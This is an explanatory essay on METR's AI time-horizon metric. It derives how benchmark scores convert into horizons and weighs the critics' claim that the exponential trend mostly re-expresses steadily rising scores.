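# Whether growth in AI time horizons says more than rising benchmark scores

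## How a time horizon is computed from benchmark results

The time horizon of an AI agent is the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled human two hours. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the plot with helping to set off the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

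Whether that exponential tells anyone more than "models keep scoring better" depends on how METR gets from test results to a number of hours.

### Why METR measures in human time

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and its raw score is the share that an agent completes. This score cannot go above 100%, so once agents solve nearly everything, the benchmark stops separating stronger agents from weaker ones. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, whose percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, calls this the most critical limitation of existing benchmarks. Without a fixed relation between scores, models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) cannot be meaningfully compared. The paper also says that many benchmarks consist of artificial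 tasks, and that designers often pick questions because current models fail them, which skews the comparison with people.

Task length has no ceiling. A job can take a person three seconds or three months, and a minute is a minute in both cases. Kwa and colleagues even allow for an infinite horizon: an AI that could do everything human experts can, at the chosen success rate, would have one. (Any actual set of tasks does stop somewhere, so the ceiling comes back in practice.)

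### Timing people, then running agents

Before testing agents, METR needs to know how long each task takes a human. For most of the longer tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

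METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, counting only successful attempts. If one person finishes in 20 minutes and another in 80, the geometric mean is 40 minutes, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer. The ordinary mean would be 50. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human completion times tend to differ by multiples rather than fixed amounts, and because it predicted models' performance better. For 21 tasks they had no usable human time, so they relied on researchers' estimates.

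METR then runs agents on the tasks. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software through which the model runs commands and uses tools. In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Some tasks yield a graded score, which METR converts to pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance.

The calculation does not use the time an agent takes to finish a task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs unattended for two hours. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is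 more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix brings up a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR now has a list of attempts, each with the task's length and whether the agent passed or failed. To turn this list into one number, METR uses the base-2 logarithm of each task's length in minutes, which is the number of times 1 must double to reach that length. Lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes have logarithms of 0, 1, 2 and 3. On this scale, the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

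METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer on the logarithmic scale:

success = σ(k(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task length, h the agent's time horizon and k the slope. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task length must double to reach the horizon. Multiplying it by k gives the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The function σ converts the log-odds into a probability. The log-odds fall by k with each doubling of task length. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

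Logistic regression, a standard procedure, finds the values of h and k that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Passes on long tasks raise h, and fails on short tasks lower it. k is large when the agent passes nearly every task up to some length and fails nearly every longer one, and it gets smaller as passes and fails become more mixed across all lengths.

OpenAI's model o1, for example, succeeded almost every time on tasks of up to half a minute. It averaged 54% on the main body of tasks, which run from one minute to 30 hours, and 7% on a handful of eight-hour research tasks. The curve that best fits these results starts near 100%, slopes down as tasks get longer, and crosses 50% at about 39 minutes, which is o1's time horizon.

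Kwa and colleagues report that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. The log-odds at 80% are ln 4, or about 1.39, and a factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so the slope k is typically near 0.6. If we use that value in place of o1's own, the curve gives o1 a 64% chance of success on a 20-minute task, 35% on a 78-minute task and 10% on an eight-hour task. The eight-hour estimate is close to the 7% that o1 actually scored at that length.

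A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks that differ a lot in how often the model succeeds. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some details of the fit matter for later arguments:

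- METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a large family of near-duplicates doesn't dominate.
- Each agent gets its own fit, so adding a new model leaves the older horizons where they were. Item-response theory, the branch of test statistics from which METR borrowed the curve, usually estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. METR takes difficulty from the human clock instead, and ability then comes out in minutes.
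- The software also applies regularisation, a penalty that holds fitted values back from extremes. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in this penalty had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

### What is in the task suite

METR computes scores and horizons from a fixed set of tasks called its task suite. The March 2025 suite (TH1) has 170 tasks and three main parts.

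| Part | Tasks | Human time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Picking out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes); writing a script that converts data between formats, with the rules left to infer from examples (56 minutes) |
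| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Cutting the running time of a script that trains a language model, without changing what the script does |

The seven RE-Bench tasks, unlike the others, are open-ended, so they have no completion time to measure. METR sets the length of each at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

SWAA exists to measure early models. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task and GPT-3.5 completed 1% of them, so without easier tasks the plot would have to begin with GPT-4 in 2023. SWAA separates the earlier models clearly, with GPT-2 scoring 40%, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. Kwa and colleagues wrote these tasks without looking at how any model did on them. METR's staff supplied the human times using a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, which can far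 exceed the length of a two-second task.

Together the parts cover task lengths from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings. The lengths are roughly log-uniform, meaning that each doubling of task length contains about the same number of tasks. For example, eight log-uniform tasks might take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 minutes. If they were instead spaced evenly in minutes over the same range, they would take about 1, 19, 37, 55, 74, 92, 110 and 128 minutes. With no tasks between 1 and 19 minutes, the results could hardly distinguish an agent with a 3-minute time horizon from one with a 12-minute horizon.

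The tasks are only roughly evenly spread across doublings in length. SWAA's 66 tasks cover about five doublings, or 13 tasks per doubling, while the longer tasks average about ten. But most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between them limits what they can measure there. Success rates also jump across the gap, which a smooth curve cannot fit. The family weights affect the balance too, because SWAA has only five families and its 66 tasks therefore carry no more weight than about 18 unrelated tasks would.

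In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, an enlarged version of its task suite with 228 tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this suite, then in use, had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for those very long tasks were more often guesses.

Kwa and colleagues reran their analysis with the tasks reweighted to distributions other than log-uniform, and they describe their results as largely robust to the changes. This reduces the concern about uneven spacing, but it does not address how a logarithmic scale affects a steady rise in scores.

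### From horizons to a trend

In the last step, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR uses release dates only at this stage. The curve-fitting that produces each horizon therefore doesn't force newer models to have longer ones.

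In the 2025 paper, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling between eleven and twelve times in a little over six years. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time is almost the same for 80% horizons, at 204 days. When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, it combined the new estimates with the old estimates for the earliest models. The combined line gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old suite alone gave at that point.

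The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR picked tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the trend line shifts up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

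Since then the pace has picked up. There were already signs of this in the 2025 paper, where the horizon doubled every 172 days for models from 2023 onwards on the tasks without SWAA, though the difference from the long-run figure was within the margin of error. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new suite, TH2, which includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the update's main figures from the news site The Information, the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than o1's 39 minutes. The change of pace is still large, since doubling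 every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with about 3.4 for doubling every 207 days.

Critics object that ordinary progress could produce a curve like this. If an agent solves the eight tasks described above from shortest to longest, adding one each year, its raw score rises by 12.5 points a year while its horizon doubles. They argue that on any suite with log-uniform task lengths, a steady rise in scores will look like exponential growth in horizons, and that METR's plot may be showing the same rise in different units.

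## Converting a benchmark score into a time horizon

In the eight-task example, the agent passes every task up to some length and fails every longer one. Real agents fail some short tasks and pass some long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve instead of looking for a cut-off. The critics' argument still holds, as long as the horizon isn't close to the length of the suite's shortest or longest tasks.

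### The score is the average height of the curve

Suppose a suite has eleven tasks, each twice as long as the one before, from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours). An agent has a horizon of 32 minutes and a slope k of 0.6, which is typical of the models METR has measured. METR's curve gives the agent's chance of success on each task, and the average of these chances is its expected raw score. The table compares this agent with one whose horizon is twice as long.

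| Task length (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a 32-minute horizon (%) | 95 | 92 | 86 | 77 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 23 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 50 |
| Success with a 64-minute horizon (%) | 97 | 95 | 92 | 86 | 77 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 23 | 14 | 8 | 58 |

The lower row is the upper row shifted one place to the right, with a 97% added at the short end and a 5% dropped from the long end. This raises the total by about 92 percentage points, or a little over 8 points per task. Another doubling of the horizon, to 128 minutes, would again add about 8 points. So each doubling raises the score by about the same amount, even though the agent's success rate has no sharp cut-off.

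The same reasoning works in reverse, from a score to a horizon, because of how logistic regression behaves. Once it has found the best-fitting h and k, the average success that the curve predicts over the suite equals the average success that the agent achieved. If the curve predicted too little success overall, a slightly longer horizon would make the observed results more probable, so the procedure would not have stopped there. An agent's raw score is therefore the average height of its fitted curve over the tasks in the suite. (METR weights tasks by family, so the score has to use the same weights.)

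### Deriving the formula

Let x = log₂ t, where t is a task's length, and H = log₂ h, where h is the agent's horizon. Tasks in the suite range from x = a to x = b, so the suite covers W = b − a doublings of task length. The agent succeeds at a task with probability σ(k(H − x)), as in METR's fit.

If the suite is log-uniform and has many tasks, we can treat the tasks as a continuous spread from a to b. *Measurement precision test construction and best test design* (Pedler, 1993) examined the same approximation for exams with evenly spaced question difficulties. The approximation changed the calculated standard error of a test taker's ability by less than 0.0001 once the exam had 50 questions.

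The mean score S is then the area under the curve between a and b, divided by the width:

S = (1/W) ∫ₐᵇ σ(k(H − x)) dx

The integral of σ(k(H − x)) is −(1/k) ln(1 + exp(k(H − x))), where exp(u) means e raised to the power u. Putting in the two ends gives

S = [ln(1 + exp(k(H − a))) − ln(1 + exp(k(H − b)))] / (kW)

This looks awkward, but most of it disappears away from the ends of the suite. If the horizon is several doublings above the shortest task, exp(k(H − a)) is much larger than 1, and the first logarithm is close to k(H − a). If the horizon is also several doublings below the longest task, exp(k(H − b)) is close to zero, and so is the second logarithm. What remains is k(H − a)/(kW), where the slope cancels:

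S ≈ (H − a)/W

The score is roughly the fraction of the suite's doublings that lie below the horizon. Rearranging gives H ≈ a + WS. In minutes, with t_min and t_max for the shortest and longest tasks, this becomes

h ≈ t_min × (t_max/t_min)^S

The score is now in the exponent, so a steady rise in the score makes the horizon H grow exponentially, which is the critics' point. If the score rises by r a year (r = 0.2 for 20 percentage points), H doubles rW times a year, or once every 1/(rW) years.

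A suite's designers can't speed up the trend by making W larger, at least in the middle of the range. If a suite covers twice as many doublings, the same improvement in an agent raises its score by half as many points, and rW stays the same. Two log-uniform suites of different widths should therefore give the same doubling time, even though their raw scores rise at different speeds. This is an advantage of horizons over scores even if the critics are right about where the exponential comes from.

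The mathematics is much older than METR's plot. Wright and Douglas, in *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing* (1975), derived it for educational tests, where an examiner wants to turn the share of correct answers into a measure of ability. They used the Rasch model, the simplest model in item-response theory, which has one ability per test taker, one difficulty per question and a common slope. METR's curve has the same form if every agent shares the same k, with H as the ability and x as the difficulty. Wright and Douglas also solved the equation in the direction needed here. In the present notation, their result is

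H = a + WS + (1/k) ln[(1 − exp(−kWS)) / (1 − exp(−kW(1 − S)))]

The first two terms are the short formula. The last term corrects for the ends of the suite. It is zero at a score of 50%, lengthens the horizon at higher scores and shortens it at lower ones.

### A suite from 1 to 1,024 minutes

For a suite with many tasks spread log-uniformly from 1 to 1,024 minutes, W is 10 because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The short formula then reduces to h ≈ 2^(10S) minutes, so each 10-point increase in score doubles the time horizon.

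| Raw score | Horizon from the short formula | Horizon with the correction, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 30% | 8 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 40% | 16 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 60% | 64 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 70% | 128 minutes | 155 minutes |
| 80% | 256 minutes | 384 minutes |

If the best agents gain 20 points a year, the short formula gives a doubling every six months. An agent at 40% has a horizon of 16 minutes, and a year later its successor at 60% has a horizon of about an hour. With the correction, the horizon grows from 15 to 69 minutes over the same year, doubling every 5.4 months.

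The difference comes from the shortest and longest tasks in the suite. As in the eleven-task table, lengthening the horizon moves the curve to the right, so the score gains at the short end and loses a little at the long end. Each doubling raises the score by (success on the shortest tasks − success on the longest tasks)/W. Wright and Douglas use this relation to calculate how precisely a test measures. The short formula assumes 100% success at one end and none at the other, which gives 10 points per doubling. With k = 0.6 and a horizon of 32 minutes, the agent passes 95% of one-minute tasks and 5% of 1,024-minute tasks, so a doubling adds 9 points. At a horizon of 256 minutes, the agent passes 23% of the longest tasks, and a doubling adds only 7.6 points. Steady gains in score therefore correspond to horizon growth somewhat faster than exponential, especially as the score nears 100%.

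METR's 2025 suite covers nearly 17 doublings, so if it were exactly log-uniform, each doubling of the time horizon would correspond to about 6 percentage points of score. A reader's comment under *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025 on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. The commenter notes that Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The short formula gives factors of 1.8 and 2.8 from the score differences alone. The commenter adds that on a plot of raw scores, a sceptic could have said that the same year of heavy investment bought another 10%.

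Three models provide only a weak test, and comparing them checks the ratios between horizons, not the number of hours. But the comparison shows how much the conversion changes the way the results look. A nine-point difference is a small part of the suite, and because the suite covers such a wide range of task lengths, it is also a factor of almost three in task length.

### The percentile rule

For other suites, a rougher rule needs no integral. If the tasks are ordered from shortest to longest, an agent that scores 70% has a horizon of roughly the length of the task 70% of the way along. This is because an agent that passed every task up to its horizon and none beyond it would score exactly the share of tasks up to that length. If the suite gives some tasks more weight than others, both the score and the position in the order have to include the weights.

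Another comment under *How to game the METR plot* states this rule for log-uniform suites and explains why an S-shaped curve barely changes the answer. The curve is symmetric about its 50% point. With a slope of 0.6, an agent fails 35% of tasks one doubling shorter than its horizon and passes 35% of tasks one doubling longer. When the suite has equal numbers of both, these failures and passes cancel, and the score is the same as with a clean cut-off.

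In an uneven suite they don't cancel exactly, so the rule gives only a rough horizon. It still shows that an agent must pass more additional tasks to extend its horizon by a given factor where task lengths are closely spaced than where they are sparse. METR's suite has a gap between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so by the percentile rule a horizon could grow sixteenfold across it while the score hardly changed.

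A steady rise in score implies a steady doubling time as long as the curve keeps its shape on the logarithmic scale as agents improve, even if it isn't symmetric. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts a proposal by Ord in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human time, so its success rate halves with each horizon added to the task's length. This curve has a long tail towards short tasks and a steep drop towards long ones. On the suite from 1 to 1,024 minutes, a score of 50% then implies a horizon of about 40 minutes instead of 32. But the horizons for other middling scores lengthen by nearly the same factor, so 20 points a year still means a doubling about every six months. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on, which would change the shape of the curve again but not this argument.

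### If the lengths were evenly spaced in minutes

The result would be different on a suite with the same range but with task lengths spread evenly in minutes. Half the tasks would take longer than 512 minutes, and only about 3% would take less than 32. For an agent with a clean cut-off, the percentile rule gives

h ≈ t_min + S × (t_max − t_min)

A score of 40% now means a horizon of 410 minutes, 60% means 615, and 80% means 819. Gaining 20 points a year therefore increases the horizon linearly, by about 205 minutes a year. On the log-uniform suite, the same three scores gave 16, 64 and 256 minutes by the short formula.

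A group of agents would show the same growth in time horizon on either suite, although their scores would follow different paths. Agents with horizons that doubled from 32 minutes to 1,024 would gain 10 points per doubling on the log-uniform suite. On the evenly spaced one, still assuming clean cut-offs, they would score about 3%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The percentile rule would turn both sets of scores back into the same horizons. Which path of scores corresponds to exponential growth therefore depends on how the task lengths are spaced.

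The contrast also depends on the clean cut-off. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, an agent's success rate takes between four and five doublings to fall from 80% to 20%. Three quarters of the tasks in the evenly spaced suite lie within its last two doublings, from 256 to 1,024 minutes. Compared with the width of the curve, these tasks are nearly all the same length, and the percentile rule breaks down: a score of 50% corresponds to a horizon of about 400 minutes, not 512. Averaging the curve over the whole suite gives these scores:

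| Horizon | Raw score on the evenly spaced suite, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 128 minutes | 30% |
| 256 minutes | 41% |
| 512 minutes | 55% |
| 1,024 minutes | 67% |

Each doubling of the time horizon adds 12 or 13 points to the score. Over this range, steady gains in score therefore produce nearly exponential growth in horizons, even though the suite is far from log-uniform. Linear growth in horizons would require much steeper curves than METR finds.

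This weakens one version of the objection, in which the log-uniform spacing of the tasks creates the exponential by itself. The curve is already a function of the logarithm of task length, so agents move along a logarithmic scale however the tasks are spaced. The comment that sets out the percentile rule similarly argues that any circularity in the method comes from treating log time as the natural scale for competence, and that the particular curve METR fits matters little.

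### What the conversion assumes

Turning a score into a horizon in this way relies on three assumptions about the agents and the suite.

- Success falls as tasks get longer. The score alone cannot confirm this. Wright and Douglas show that in the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains everything the test can reveal about a person's ability, and it makes no difference which answers were correct. With a fixed slope, then, an agent that passes a random half of the log-uniform suite gets the same 32-minute horizon as one that passes every task up to 32 minutes and none beyond. The fall with length also has to be fairly even on the logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian find that this holds for much of METR's range but that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

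- One slope serves all agents. At a score of 50% the slope makes no difference, but further from the middle it does. On the suite from 1 to 1,024 minutes, a score of 80% gives a horizon of 4.7 hours if k is 1 and 11 hours if k is 0.4. If newer agents had systematically shallower curves than older ones, their horizons would grow faster than their scores suggest. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the analyst replaced the usual separate slopes with a single one for all models, tried several other curves as well, and tested each version by hiding a family of tasks and predicting how a model would do on it. The single slope predicted best on both measures of error. The extra slopes apparently added more noise than information, so this assumption is in better shape than the assumption about length.

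- The horizon lies inside the suite's range, preferably a few doublings from either end. Beyond the longest task there are no results to say where the curve crosses 50%, and the answer depends on the assumed slope. At a score of 100% the correction term becomes infinite, and the score no longer determines a horizon at all.

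## Testing whether scores alone reproduce the published trend

The formulas for converting scores into horizons assume an evenly filled suite and the same slope for every agent. METR's suite has gaps, and METR gives each agent its own slope, so the conversion might have failed on the real data. It worked when the LessWrong user shash42 tried it in *How to game the METR plot* in December 2025.

### Horizons rebuilt from total scores

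shash42 used the total score that METR reported for each model, the distribution of task lengths in the suite, and a slope of 0.7 for all models, which is not far from METR's typical value. With the slope fixed, only one horizon matches a given score. Plotted against release dates, the horizons rebuilt in this way followed a straight line on the logarithmic scale, as METR's do.

The calculation contains no information about which tasks a model passed.

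shash42 concluded that a horizon may add little to a model's accuracy. The post also blamed the curve: once METR assumes a logistic function (the S-shaped curve), the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically". The evidence for these two claims is very different. The replies under the post largely refute the claim about the curve, while the claim that horizons add little holds up well.

### Replacing the curve

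In one reply, a METR employee commenting in a personal capacity replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, so that success fell by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of task length. The line fitted some models very badly and the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. shash42 made the fair point that a straight line on this scale isn't very different from a logistic curve.

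Another reader had run a test that avoids this objection because it assumes no overall shape. For each task length in a fine grid (one minute, two minutes, three minutes and so on), the test estimates the success rate mainly from tasks of similar length, and keeps the length if a 50% rate is consistent with the data. The remaining lengths form a range for the model's horizon, and the reader plotted the median of each range. The overall trend was similar to METR's, though the ranges were somewhat wider because METR also fits its curve to results from much shorter and much longer tasks, which help locate the 50% point.

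shash42 responded by "updating toward the logistic fit not mattering". The concession covered only the curve. shash42 still saw a risk in the choice of tasks, whose topics match what the leading AI companies train their models to do.

METR has since tried about ten alternative methods, including several that assume no particular curve. The analysis concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is the most sensitive to the choice of method because it is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and most other models' horizons varied less.

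For a single model, the curve can matter more than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of METR's tasks between one and two hours long and none of those between two and four hours. These results alone would suggest a horizon of about two hours. METR's original estimate was 59 minutes, because the curve has to fall smoothly, so the failures on longer tasks also lower it for shorter ones. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only six tasks were in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such tasks for safety reasons.

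A twofold error in a time horizon is one doubling, and the long-run trend covers more than eleven doublings. The trend therefore holds even when changing the curve visibly moves individual points. Over a single year, the same error would matter a great deal, especially if it affected only the newest models.

The METR employee attributes the exponential trend to the data, saying that task lengths are spread roughly evenly over the doublings and that models' raw scores on these tasks have been rising roughly linearly. The employee adds that models consistently do worse on longer tasks, so a single number can reasonably summarise their results. The employee therefore accepts most of the critics' account of where the trend comes from and rejects only the part about the logistic curve.

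### Checking the conversion against published horizons

The thread's scores (66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5) allow a closer check than the rounded "twice" and "three times" given with them. METR gave the three models horizons of 94, 138 and 289 minutes on the original suite, TH1. By the short formula, each percentage point on TH1 corresponds to about a sixth of a doubling in horizon.

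| Comparison | Rise in score | Ratio of horizons, short formula | Ratio with the correction for the suite's ends, k = 0.6 | Published ratio, TH1 | Published ratio, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 points | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 5 points | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 9 points | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The formula predicts the first step well and somewhat underestimates the second. Rounding could explain much of the difference. If each score is rounded to a whole percentage point, a reported gap of 5 points could be anything from 4 to 6, which changes the predicted ratio by up to 12%. TH1 also has only 14 tasks between one and four hours, or seven per doubling, so extending a horizon in this range takes fewer additional passes than the formula assumes.

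The formula's errors are about as large as the variation in METR's own figures. When METR reran five models on the TH1 tasks with different evaluation software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The last column of the table gives the results after METR also changed the tasks. This column does not test the formula, because the scores in the thread come from the older suite, but the larger of the two steps in TH1 became the smaller one in TH1.1. Given this much variation, a prediction of 1.8 or 1.9 against a published 2.1 is about as good as anyone could expect.

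The short formula is much worse at predicting the horizons themselves. Starting from METR's shortest task, at one second, it gives the three models horizons of 35, 56 and 99 minutes, between a third and two-fifths of the published values. The suite's gap in task lengths between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes lowers these estimates. The models would have passed most tasks of that length, so omitting such tasks lowers their scores without shortening their true horizons. shash42's version accounted for the gap by using the actual distribution of task lengths.

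The formula also gives an estimate of how much the gaming in the post's title could matter. Descriptions of METR's tasks are public, and shash42 argued that a company could train a model on similar tasks, even inadvertently, and get a much longer horizon by passing just one or two more. On a suite of 170 tasks, consistently passing one more task adds 0.6 points to the raw score and about 7% to the horizon. Passing seven more of the 14 tasks that take between one and four hours would add about 60% to the horizon. Raw scores could be gamed in the same way, but those seven tasks would add only 4 points.

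### Why the number of passes is enough

The reconstruction works because of the result that Wright and Douglas gave for the Rasch model, in which only the number of correct answers matters. For METR's curve, the result follows from the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. As before, H is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, x is that of a task's length, and k is the slope. Let y be 1 if the agent passes an attempt and 0 if it fails. For given values of H and k, the logarithm of the probability of all the observed results is

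L = kH Σy − k Σxy − Σ ln(1 + exp(k(H − x)))

where each sum runs over all attempts. METR gives the same expression in a less expanded form, with weights for task families.

If every agent has the same k, an agent's horizon is the H that maximizes L. The first term of L contains Σy, the number of passes. The second term depends on which tasks the agent passed, but it does not contain H, so it changes L by the same amount at every horizon and cannot affect which one is best. The third term contains H and the task lengths but no results. The number of passes is therefore the only fact about the agent's performance that affects its horizon, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

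For example, an agent might pass a 256-minute task and fail a 4-minute one. With k = 0.6, this result is about 37 times less probable than the reverse, whether the agent's horizon is ten minutes or ten hours. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one horizon over the other, though it does give a reason to doubt the model or the assumed slope.

With METR's weights, the sufficient statistic is the weighted number of passes, but METR reports that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

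### What a separate slope adds

METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each agent, so k is no longer fixed and the second term of L matters. That term contains Σxy, the sum of the log lengths of the tasks the agent passed. METR's procedure therefore uses both how many attempts each agent passed and how long the tasks in those attempts were.

If two agents have the same high score, the one with the shallower curve gets the longer horizon, even though its failures are more scattered and include more of the short tasks. Because its curve falls more gradually, it has to cross 50% at a much longer task length to reach the same average over the suite.

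METR found the same effect in real data. Its analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into passes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to account for failures on easy tasks. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large reduction. If all models shared the same slope, this could not happen to any of them, because an additional pass would always lengthen the horizon.

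METR's analyst first tested a milder change, which pulled each model's slope towards the average without making them all equal. Predictions for hidden task families kept improving as the pull grew stronger, so the analyst tried the limiting case, a single slope for all models, which predicted best. With that single slope, Opus 4.6's time horizon is a little over 8 hours instead of the published 12, so nearly a third of the published figure came from giving the model its own slope, which made predictions slightly worse.

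Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 228 tasks and 26 models. They hid about a fifth of the task families at a time and judged the predictions on twelve measures (four ways of scoring errors, each with three ways of weighting tasks). The common slope predicted better on eleven of them. They also estimated the models' abilities with a more elaborate item-response model, which gives each task its own difficulty. After they rescaled these abilities with two constants, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). The horizons from their own model were visibly less close to METR's. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring a general ability on the suite, expressed in minutes.

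A common slope also makes horizons at other success rates redundant. If k is 0.6 for every model, each 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. METR fits a separate slope for each model, so the rates can differ somewhat. But a note by one of the original paper's main authors, published by METR (2026), warns that the 80% figures are not fully independent estimates, because two fitted numbers have to describe the whole curve. The nearly equal doubling times of 204 and 207 days in the 2025 paper therefore only weakly confirm each other.

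Fitting each agent's slope separately is still useful as a check. An agent that passed tasks at random, regardless of length, would get a slope near zero, which would show that its horizon is meaningless. With a fixed slope, this problem would not be visible, and a series of such agents with steadily rising scores would produce an exponential trend. The trend line alone is therefore not evidence that models fail because tasks are long.

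### Most tasks are all or nothing

In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on the same task all pass or all fail in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in about 60% of cases if each run were an independent draw, with the probability that the fitted curve gives for the task's length. (The 60% figure is this high because many tasks are far shorter or far longer than a given agent's horizon, so the outcome is hardly in doubt.) A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each two-hour task.

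Near the horizon, the contrast is much sharper. METR launches six runs of each task. If each run had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs would all agree only 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

A 50% horizon therefore mostly describes the share of tasks a model can complete, which makes it even more like an ordinary score, also a share of tasks. It also means that rerunning a failed task will often not help.

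Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and found that they differ a lot. METR's curve has no separate term for these differences. A statistician who works with METR replied that the curve's slope reflects them, because when some one-hour tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it, success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. On this view, the typical slope of 0.6 is shallow largely because task length predicts difficulty only loosely, and much less because agents are erratic.

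Repeated runs of a task add less information than runs of new tasks would. METR has 1,360 results per model, from eight runs of each of 170 tasks, but if the eight runs of a task usually agree, the evidence is closer to 170 results. METR allows for this in its confidence intervals by resampling task families and tasks as well as runs, which is part of why the intervals are so wide. On TH1, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

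### What the scores do not supply

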